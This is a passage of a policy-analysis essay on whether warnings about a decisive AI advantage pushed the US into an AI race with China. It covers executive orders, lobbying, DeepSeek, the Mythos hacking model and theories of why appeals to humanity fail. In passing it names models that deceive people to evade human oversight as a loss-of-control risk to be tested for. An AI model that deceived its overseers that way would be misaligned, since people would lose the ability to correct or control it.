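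The order's toughest rules covered large general-purpose models that could do serious harm. Its drafters gave three examples: helping amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading "human control or oversight" through deception. The third is close to what the AI risk community means by loss of control. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government how it was protecting the model and how the model had done in safety tests. Probably no model then on the market had needed that many calculations to train.

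A year later Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, aimed mainly at the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Foreign rivals featured more prominently in it, and Biden warned that the United States could lose ground to them if it did not act with "responsible speed". He told agencies to adopt the best commercial models, attract foreign experts and help protect AI laboratories from spies.

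He also gave a large role to the AI Safety Institute, a small body the Commerce Department announced in the same week as the 2023 order. The institute had to seek developers' agreement to test at least two leading models before release. It would check whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, do harm on their own, or automate the development of other dangerous models. He treated AI that builds better AI as a hazard to test for, although the decisive-advantage claim relies on it as the route to victory.

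Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. Three days later he made "global AI dominance" official policy and asked for a plan to achieve it. His advisers published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" in July 2025. It opens with the claim, quoted in Transformer, that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan explains victory in largely commercial terms, saying that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits.

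In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission. His order invoked the Manhattan Project, as the congressional commission had done a year earlier, but set up a scientific programme. The Energy Department had to combine its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI agents into one research platform. It then had to choose at least 20 scientific problems and show within 270 days that the platform could work on one of them.

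In his January 2026 AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first", called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and ordered seven projects to set the pace. He also wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. His statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" alarmed safety researchers.

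| Document | Race | Decisive or lasting advantage | AGI as a goal | Loss of control | Main orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | No, but America should lead | No | No | Yes, as models that deceive people to escape oversight | Developers of the largest models report their training and safety tests |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Partly, as a risk of losing ground | No, only an edge worth keeping | No | Partly, through tests for harmful autonomous behaviour | Agencies adopt AI faster; the AI Safety Institute tests leading models |
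| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Partly, as "dominance" that America must maintain | No | Indirectly, through research on understanding and controlling AI | Cut regulation, build data centres, export American AI |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | Yes | Partly, as technological dominance | No | No | Build an AI platform for science |
| Hegseth memo, January 2026 | Yes | Partly, as military dominance | No | Only as "imperfect alignment", a risk to accept | Seven fast projects; new models within 30 days |

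None of the five makes AGI a goal, and none claims that the winner could never be caught. The Action Plan comes nearest, opening with a quotation from Trump about achieving and maintaining "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, which sounds permanent. But its method is to sell American chips, models and software abroad, and a country that expected to disarm its rivals within a few years would have little need to worry about their choice of supplier.

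Readers have still found an AGI race in the plan. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, presents it as part of a strategy for AGI that assumes a "decisive race with Beijing", like the races to build the bomb and dominate space. The article objects that AI has no single threshold that gives anyone a decisive advantage, and that the economic benefits go to whoever spreads the technology fastest. Apart from the dispute over chip exports, Trump's advisers could have agreed with much of this, since a large part of the plan is about spreading American AI at home and abroad. The language of a winner-take-all race was so familiar by then that both critics and supporters could read it into a plan with a different goal.

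### How much of the danger survived

On the public record, the accusation is wrong about the Biden administration. Both of its documents treat loss of control, or something close to it, as a reason for the government to act. They came from a White House where Ben Buchanan, the former CSET researcher who had helped design the chip controls, advised on AI. The officials with the closest ties to the AI risk community kept most of the warning about danger, and the officials who later removed much of it had weaker ties. If that part of the warning had simply been lost on the way to government, the officials who heard it most directly would probably have been the first to leave it out.

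Several facts limit how much credit the Biden administration deserves. The reporting rules depended on an executive order, which the next president could cancel, and the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version in 2024 but never finished it. Testing before release was voluntary, while agencies had to follow the instructions to adopt AI faster. Officials may also have been less cautious than their public documents suggest. They told Axios in private that almost everything came back to China, and part of the 2024 memorandum is classified.

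Biden's officials may also have made safety measures easier to remove by writing AI policy as national security policy. In a memorandum about keeping an edge over rivals, testing is one way to keep that edge, so a successor who thinks testing slows the country down can drop it and still pursue the same goal. However, Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal the 2023 order, and he would probably have done so however Biden had worded it.

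Trump's advisers did cite the race as their reason for rescinding the order. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the release showed that Trump had been right to rescind it. According to Transformer, he said Biden had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". As the accusers describe, Sacks used a rival's progress to argue against a precaution, even though a model can be hard to control whether or not China has one like it.

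Rendall and colleagues conclude that the administration has pursued dominance with little concern for whether superintelligent AI would have the right goals. They also mention job cuts in early 2025 that threatened many of the government's AI specialists, including some who worked on safety. On the whole they are right, but the Action Plan says more about the danger than its title suggests. It acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, and it proposes a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and methods of control. The main reason it gives is that defence and other work where lives are at stake need predictable AI.

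In June 2025 the Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre still had to work with companies on tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and it was newly asked to assess foreign systems. Officials kept the work on dangers that an enemy could exploit but said less about danger from the AI itself.

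Hegseth's sentence is a special case because he mentions the danger and then accepts it. The AI risk community uses "alignment" to mean making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, but officials also use the word for agreement between departments, and the sentence makes some sense either way. On the first reading, Hegseth weighed the danger of falling behind against the chance of an accident and decided to race. But he was writing about putting existing models to military use, where an accident might kill people without threatening the species. His sentence shows that he was willing to take risks, but not that he had considered superintelligence and decided to gamble on it.

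Britain responded more to warnings about AI's dangers than to the prospect of a decisive advantage. In November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and other governments signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. Sunak also founded an AI Safety Institute to test those models. He had heard much the same warnings as American officials, in some cases from the same people, but he did not propose a British crash programme to build AGI. Britain had little chance of winning a race to AGI, so the prospect of a decisive advantage gave it less reason to enter one.

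In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious security risks, including crime, cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The timing makes the new name look like a concession to Washington, but the institute's work changed less than the new name suggests. That July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, which suggests it was still concerned about loss of control.

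The best evidence against the accusation is that Biden and Xi Jinping, who had the power to make policy, endorsed restraint. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Three days later, the commission that advises Congress called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, but it could only recommend policy.

The understanding was a modest statement, with no inspections or penalties, on a point where neither government wanted to act differently. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would observe such a limit. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and think a weaker state that was losing ground might find automation attractive. Even so, the two leaders had publicly agreed that one use of AI was too dangerous for both countries. Biden would have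 found that hard to do if his administration had believed every limit on AI helped Beijing.

### A race without AGI

Trump's White House is the best place to apply the dependence test, because Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan rejected the belief that AGI was near. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a mixed reception, Sacks argued that the predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. He said that the forecasters had expected one model to improve itself and move far ahead of the others, but that the leading models were close in ability and kept overtaking each other.

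Sacks had rejected the decisive-advantage claim almost point by point, but he kept talking about a race. He meant a race to spread American technology around the world, which is a contest for market share. The leader in such a contest can lose ground one year and regain it the next, and the loser never becomes helpless.

The sensible policy on chips depends on what a country is racing for. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take that as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently adopted a racing posture. They are right about a race to AGI, but the sale was a way of competing in a race for market share.

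The administration wasn't consistent about market share either. The Action Plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls and new controls on parts of chipmaking equipment, which a government interested only in sales would not have wanted. As Transformer points out, officials disagreed about whether AGI was close. Jacob Helberg, who had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, became an under secretary of state. In September 2026, Trump said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a remark quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Later that month, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord whose title referred to superintelligence.

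The test shows fairly clearly that officials can believe in a race, issue orders in its name and cut safety rules because of it without thinking that AGI is near or that its first owner will rule the world. Anyone who claims that the race framing depends on the decisive-advantage claim has to explain why people who thought the claim was nonsense still accepted the framing.

The decisive-advantage claim may still have mattered, because a policy can outlast the reason for it. The claim could have helped make the race respectable between 2023 and 2024, and by 2025 the race may have had enough support without it. The party in power, the president's donors and the state of the technology all changed at about the same time as the advisers' beliefs, so the comparison can't easily separate one cause from another.

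Sacks and Krishnan also had reasons besides the evidence to dislike AGI warnings. Both came from technology investing, and people who warned about AGI usually wanted to regulate the companies that investors like them had backed. The case for regulating AGI now was weaker if it was far away, while the race was useful to them with or without AGI. This doesn't make them insincere, but they were partly objecting to the proposed regulation when they rejected both the danger and the community's account of what the winner would gain.

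### Why appeals to humanity tend to lose

Officials in two quite different administrations found it easier to talk about the nation than about humanity. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, thought this was usual. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a practical framework for security policy centred on human survival. In his thesis, which Futerman had used to argue against Aschenbrenner, he then asked why the great powers had so rarely acted on anything like it.

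His theory extends the idea of securitisation to threats against all of humanity, a version scholars call macrosecuritisation. A scientist or statesman with some authority declares that a technology could destroy humankind and proposes a way out, such as a treaty. The great powers are the decisive audience because they own most of the dangerous technology and only they can give it up. The appeal succeeds only if they agree that the threat is real, calls for exceptional action and matters more than their other concerns.

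In Sears's account, warnings that a technology threatens humanity fail so often because they compete with warnings that it threatens the nation if a rival gets it first. Governments have to restrain themselves and trust some form of inspection to protect humanity, but they have to get ahead and keep secrets to protect the nation. A government can't do much toward one goal without giving up the other.

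Appeals to humanity are also at a disadvantage against appeals to national security. They have to persuade every great power, since a ban that one of them ignores may be worse for the rest than no ban, while an appeal to national security has to persuade only one. Once that government starts to race, its rivals have much better grounds for believing that their own security requires them to race too.

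Sears examined ten cases of threats facing the great powers. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter among those on which the powers had come to agree. They had not agreed on climate change, the loss of species, the abolition or international control of nuclear weapons, or AI. Sears reached this conclusion about AI by about the time ChatGPT appeared, before the idea of a race to AGI became popular in Washington, so governments were already treating AI as an instrument of national power before the essays of 2024.

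The case most similar to AI is the attempt to control the atomic bomb. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and Canada called for international action to stop the destructive use of atomic energy. According to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025), they proposed a United Nations commission that would seek to eliminate atomic weapons under "effective safeguards". The United States, the only country that had the bomb, was offering at least in principle to give it up.

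In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, worked out how this might be done. Its report, written largely by advisers including Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run the dangerous stages of atomic production. No country would then have a legal programme in which to hide an illegal one. If inspectors found a national uranium plant, its existence would prove cheating, and other countries would have time to react.

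Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the UN commission that June. He opened with a plain appeal to humanity's survival, which *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) uses as an epigraph: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." But Baruch had added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons, then work out the controls.

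Each government asked the other to take the first risk. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb within weeks of Hiroshima, and in July, during the talks, the American navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. When the UN commission voted for America's Baruch Plan at the end of the year, the Soviet Union abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China has the same weakness as the Baruch Plan, because it also asks the other side to take the first risk.

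Matthew Rendall, lead author on *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, builds on Sears's work to explain why governments didn't return to the idea once they understood the danger better. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of his argument, gives two reasons. The first is that leaders disagreed at the start. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, but President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. The second is that by the time most people accepted that the bomb could end civilisation, armies and alliances had grown up around it, which made it far harder to get rid of. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change before anyone can be sure that it needs changing.

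Rendall's second reason is that nuclear weapons seem to prevent major wars. Many people think they make such wars rarer, although they would make them far worse. The chance of nuclear war in any one year may be fairly low, so each generation gets the benefit and passes most of the risk to later ones. If every generation reasons like this, the bombs stay until somebody uses them. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war might well kill them, but few named it as one of their country's main problems. It seemed distant, and they felt there was nothing they could do about it.

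Rendall thinks AI could go the same way, though he is less sure about it. If keeping AI under control is a long and messy job, rather than a single hurdle of giving superintelligence the right goals, as people often assume, the danger in any one year may look small enough to accept. He borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists about AI, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. Hegseth's instruction to field new models within a month likewise concerns a single step.

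Some of the evidence for the theory is weaker than it looks. Belfield questions whether the treaty on biological weapons belongs among the successes, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also suggests limits on missile defences as a good example of great-power agreement. With only ten cases, reclassifying one or two matters. The successes may also have demanded less sacrifice, which would mean that the difficulty of restraint decided the outcome. Chemical companies found substitutes for the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and the existing nuclear powers had selfish reasons to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

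Other scholars accept that these appeals usually fail but explain the failure differently. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov compare the atomic talks of the 1940s with the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. They find that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, seeing them as a permanent part of life and therefore not something they must act on this year. Lewis-Jones argues that relying on nuclear weapons has become a routine that gives states a stable sense of identity, despite the danger. Both explanations are compatible with a rival story about the nation, but neither requires one.

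An appeal to humanity might not be safe even if it succeeded. In the subtitle of *Existential security*, a reply to Sears's article of the same main title, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether the result would be "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". Emergency measures on behalf of the whole species could give enormous authority to whoever carried them out, and people fear that the winner of an AI race would gain similar authority.

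Sears's theory weakens the accusation against the AI risk community in one way and strengthens it in another. If governments usually prefer national stories to human ones, Washington would probably have treated AI as a contest with China whatever the community had said, just as Moscow and Washington treated the bomb as a contest without the community's help. But the history of the bomb was also a reason for the community to be careful, because it gave a fair idea of which story governments would prefer if a warning said both that a technology could kill everyone and that the first country to have it would rule the world.

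Small agreements are more likely under this theory. Governments have accepted limits for the sake of humanity when the limits required little sacrifice or served their own interests anyway. The Lima understanding fits that pattern, because neither Biden nor Xi wanted a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without him. Halting the development of superintelligence would require both countries to give up something that many of their officials and companies want.

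## Other causes of the turn to racing

The US government could have started racing even without warnings of decisive advantage. The United States and China were already rivals, AI companies wanted contracts and light regulation, and a Chinese company released a surprisingly good model on the day a new president took office. AI also became much more capable, especially at finding weaknesses in other people's software. These causes acted at different times and favoured different policies, so they can be told apart, at least roughly.

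### China's plan and an older rivalry

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS warned that the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and said the contest would matter at least as much as the space race. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, noted that talk of an AI arms race was becoming more common. The loudest voices came mainly from technology companies and the defence establishment.

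The Chinese plan alarmed Americans partly because they already saw China as a rival. Governments often announce that they mean to lead an industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article about governments that drop safety rules to win the AI race, cites a European Commission plan to make Europe a global leader in AI. That plan didn't start talk of an arms race with Europe.

A rivalry like this gives a government reason to buy military AI and keep advanced technology from the other side, but no special reason to build AGI. Much of what the US government did before 2023 served those two aims. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the armed forces on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

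The chip controls of October 2022 also fit this explanation. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) report that officials wanted to cut off the supply of chips that support China's military modernisation and surveillance, "as well as its broader economy". A government might want to slow a rival's economy whether or not it thought AGI was possible.

Both major US parties wanted to stay ahead of China. Abiri quotes Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, who warned when he launched a framework for AI in June 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead" and set the rules. In his farewell address, Biden asked for safeguards but insisted that America, "not China", must lead the development of AI. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, attributes the comparison with the Cold War largely to state actors and pundits who present AI as a security matter.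 On that view, governments were already discussing AI in these terms before companies and the AI risk community joined in.

Rivalry does much less to explain why policy changed direction. The US and Chinese governments distrusted each other both in October 2023, when Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests, and in January 2025, when Trump revoked the order.

### What the companies wanted

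Technology companies were early to cite Chinese competition as an argument against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of users. Zuckerberg, who had tried to win over the Chinese government two years earlier, warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

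In a later report, the AI Now Institute argues that people with industry motives have been the main users of the arms-race idea since the mid-2010s, chiefly to resist regulation. They raised it against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022, and a bill on AI accountability. The argument was much the same whatever the bill was about, and it didn't depend on claims about superintelligence.

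Other companies cited China when asking for government money. Sam Altman reportedly made such a pitch to intelligence officials in 2017, which was unusual for its time because he described a Chinese effort to build AGI. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI later told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, and the software company Palantir, which made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Both companies benefited from a military build-up, but their arguments about China may not have won them the contracts, since both sold things that the armed forces wanted.

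Some evidence suggests that the argument passed from companies to legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses first connected the free development of AI with American values, and that some senators then did the same. But senators had been discussing China for years. At the first hearing, Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, a concern he may well have already held.

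SB 1047, a Californian bill, would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The campaign against it appealed openly to competition with China. In 2024 a website paid for by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but his stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He may have had other reasons, since the state's AI companies had given him several arguments against the bill.

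Abiri calls the general argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". A country gives up safety rules to win, and plans to fix the resulting problems afterwards from a position of strength. This makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules would have slowed companies considerably, and the country ends up safer without them. Abiri doubts all three conditions. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, which is a strong reason to doubt that a few months of faster development would produce a lasting lead. His case that good rules help innovation is weaker, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation.

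The assumption that a lead would last is a weaker version of the decisive-advantage claim. The weaker version was enough for lobbyists, because a legislator only had to believe that the lead would last long enough to justify some risk.

Abiri uses "mutually assured" to mean that China makes a similar sacrifice. He points out that Chinese regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their rules on generative AI before issuing them in July 2023. But his evidence for this half of the argument is thin. The regulators kept security assessments and strict controls on content, and he has to infer their motives from public statements because their deliberations are closed.

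### Wish lists and donations

What companies asked for and what a government did matched most closely in 2025. When the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. OpenAI cited China as a reason to build data centres faster, buy more AI for the government, and relax copyright so that companies could train models on other people's work. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic asked agencies to remove barriers to using AI quickly, but also wanted the government to be able to assess powerful systems.

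The plan that appeared in July called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction and more government purchases of AI, and it discouraged states from regulating. Its similarity to OpenAI's list is better evidence of influence than any speech. However, Trump had made "global AI dominance" official policy in January, before the companies wrote to him, and Google's submission quoted the phrase with approval. The president already wanted a race, and the companies were explaining how the policies they wanted would help him win it.

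Much of the companies' election money came too late to have shaped the plan. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million to support pro-AI candidates and oppose policies that might help China gain the lead. Meta also launched two super PACs. Politicians may court donors before the money arrives, but the sums raised can't establish that.

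Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had earlier given $1 million each to Trump's inauguration fund, together about 2.5 per cent of the record $239 million it raised. A gift of that size probably gets a chief executive only a good seat and a conversation, though the conversation can be very valuable.

Lobbying is a poor explanation for the chip controls, because the industry was divided over them. Anthropic wanted tighter controls. Nvidia called them "misguided", and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also resisted stronger ones. AI Now says the arms race has become "a double-edged sword" for such companies, which gained a patriotic argument against regulation but lost customers abroad.

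AI Now also traces the newer race policy of subsidies, public investment and export controls to the Biden administration. It argues that companies moved towards the military as the government began to treat AI as a security matter in 2024. Meta offered its Llama models for national security work that November, and Google dropped its long-standing ban on using its AI for weapons in February 2025. So some of the influence ran from the government to the companies. The timing only partly fits this argument, though, because OpenAI removed its ban on military use in January 2024, months before Biden's national security memorandum.

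Company lobbying and the AI risk community's warnings are not fully separate causes. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million. In July 2023, in testimony that Abiri quotes, Dario Amodei told Congress that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, and argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. He headed a company with a product to sell and was also one of the best-known people worried about catastrophic risk, so critics could cite his testimony to blame either the companies or the community.

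### "When the Chips Are Down"

In "When the Chips Are Down", an unpublished paper of April 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim tried to establish who had promoted the story of a race. Much of Liu's article in Transformer is based on the paper. The article traces the story from 2017 onward through advertisements, congressional testimony, submissions to government, grants, donations and the careers of officials.

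The main finding is that the narrative of a race with China had different backers under Biden and Trump, and was used to justify nearly opposite policies. Under Biden, the people and organisations who seem to have shaped official thinking included Eric Schmidt and the think tank he founded, CSET, RAND, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. They were associated with cutting off China's access to chips. Under Trump, the influential circle centred on Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel, and the policy became deregulation and exports. Samm Sacks, a China specialist whom Liu interviewed, explained the narrative's appeal in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

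This supports the accusation for the Biden years, since several of the organisations belong to the AI risk community or took its money, but for the Trump years it mostly implicates other people. It also suggests that the race continued after interest in AGI declined because each new group of sponsors could give it a different goal.

Evidence of this kind is better at showing who told the story and who stood to gain than at showing that officials would otherwise have acted differently. A fair test would also count the times when companies invoked China and lost. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and its supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without it. Invoking China evidently helps a proposal, but Congress didn't enact this one.

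### DeepSeek and the new administration

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order on AI safety. Trump had already promised to revoke the order, so R1 didn't prompt the decision. R1 also came too late to explain the chip controls or the commission's Manhattan Project proposal.

DeepSeek's R1 gave governments a reason to act, but it could support opposite policies. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek relied on the H800, a chip Nvidia had developed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Supporters of the controls could conclude that the early rules had been too loose, since a permitted chip was good enough, while opponents could conclude that scarcity had taught Chinese engineers to do more with less. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that Biden's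 restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Trump's officials partly accepted both conclusions, calling for stricter enforcement and more exports in the same plan.

DeepSeek's R1 model weakened the decisive-advantage claim, because a lead that a Chinese company could nearly close with second-best chips doesn't look permanent. Yet it strengthened the race framing by making the contest look close. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that R1 showed the race to be "very competitive". This suggests that the race framing didn't depend on the decisive-advantage claim, since evidence against the claim should then have weakened the framing too.

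The change of president probably affected AI policy more than R1 did. Trump's appointees came from companies that had spent years arguing for military AI and light regulation. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Sriram Krishnan had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. JD Vance had worked at one of Peter Thiel's venture capital firms, and Thiel gave $15 million to support his Senate campaign. Jacob Helberg had co-founded the Hill & Valley Forum, which has brought technology executives and legislators together since March 2023 to combat Chinese influence on the industry.

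Like the evidence critics use against the CSET alumni under Biden, these careers show where people encountered an idea but not whether they acted on it. Trump's case is a little clearer because policy changed within days of his taking office, while the situation in China had hardly changed.

Trump cuts regulations of many kinds, and he would have cut some of those on AI even without competition from China. Talk of a race gave him a more appealing reason than dislike of regulation. Senator Ted Cruz combined the two arguments when he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not burden developers with European-style regulations.

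The change of administration explains why the government dropped the safety rules much better than it explains the race. Biden's officials had also wanted to beat China, and Democrats in Congress still did. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to win the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell agreed that "we want to win against China".

### An order postponed

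By 2026 AI had become good enough at hacking to worry officials who had shown little interest in essays about superintelligence. Anthropic's Mythos model could find weaknesses in widely used software, and the company held it back from general release. The Associated Press reported that the banking industry was alarmed and that Trump's officials talked about Mythos repeatedly (Binkley 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). Some cybersecurity experts told Reuters that fears of unlimited hacking were overstated.

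The administration drafted an executive order in response. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), which summarises several newspapers, developers would have voluntarily given the government their most capable models between 14 and 90 days before release. Agencies would have used the time to look for dangers to banks, utilities and security systems. The plan resembled the testing rules Trump had revoked on his first day, though those had been compulsory for the largest models.

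Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May 2026 with the heads of AI companies present, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* also cites a Semafor report that Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, had pushed against the order.

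Trump postponed a safety order on race grounds, but for less than two weeks. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, published in Scientific American on 2 June, Cameron (2026) reported a new order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. The race argument may also have cut much of the maximum review period, but an administration that had built its AI policy on deregulation still asked to inspect new models.

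This episode is the best evidence that officials can respond to gains in AI capability without an essay prompting them. Policymakers have to imagine superintelligence, but government hackers can test a model that finds holes in banking software. The policy also changed within one administration, so a change of president can't explain it. Sacks's departure might explain part of it, since he opposed the order after he left and would presumably have opposed it in office.

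Aschenbrenner had predicted that a frightening demonstration would prompt the government to act. Mythos came fairly close to being one, but the government asked for 30 days' notice, where he had expected something much nearer to a takeover of the laboratories. Capability gains could still push a government to race, since a model that can find weaknesses in American banks can presumably find them in Chinese ones. But the evidence from 2026 suggests that these gains led first to inspection and defence.

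These causes weren't wholly independent of the warnings. Officials learned what Mythos could do partly from Anthropic, which had warned that the model could supercharge complex cyberattacks. A company less interested in catastrophic risk might have said less about that danger.

That September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Trump refused. He saw leadership in AI as central to the contest with China, and he and his allies dismissed the executives' worries as exaggerated or self-serving. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." He used almost the same words in May. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) observed that his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted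 even with Xi Jinping's position.

Lobbying is not a simple explanation for this refusal, because three of the most important AI companies were lobbying for the opposite. But Trump still had support from part of the industry, and he could listen to the companies that already agreed with him. In August, Zuckerberg had published an essay on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

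### The causes compared

By the four tests of influence, the rival causes compare with the decisive-advantage claim like this:

| Cause | Timing | Contact | Content | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | In place by 2017, before every policy in dispute | Clear; officials of both parties gave it as their reason | Fits chip controls and military AI, but not a project to build AGI | Strong for the controls and military spending |
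| Company lobbying | Early enough for the Action Plan; the super PACs came after it | Clear, through testimony and submissions | Fits the Action Plan closely; the industry was split over chip controls | Moderate for deregulation; Trump rejected a slowdown that leading companies wanted |
| DeepSeek's R1 | Too late for anything before 20 January 2025 | Clear; Sacks cited it | Fits both tighter and looser controls | Weak; Trump had already promised to revoke Biden's order |
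| The 2025 administration | Too late for the 2022 controls and the 2024 commission | Clear; its members made the decisions | Fits deregulation and exports | Strong for the loss of safety rules, weak for the race itself |
| Gains in capability | Mythos came too late for anything before 2026 | Clear; officials spoke about Mythos | Fits testing and cyber defence better than racing | Strong for the 2026 order |
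| Decisive-advantage claim | Doubtful for 2022, early enough from 2023 | Clear for a few officials | Clearest in the commission's call for an AGI programme | Weak for racing in general, stronger for the later chip controls |

Rivalry with China fits the evidence best, and it is the only cause that predates all the policies in dispute. It is also the least specific cause, so it passes some of the tests easily, because almost any unfriendly act towards China would be consistent with it.

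### Would governments have raced anyway?

These causes partly support one defense of the AI risk community, which is that governments would have raced whatever anyone wrote about superintelligence. Aschenbrenner said something similar about his own essay when he called it a description and not a recommendation. Whether the defense holds depends on which sense of "raced" is in dispute.

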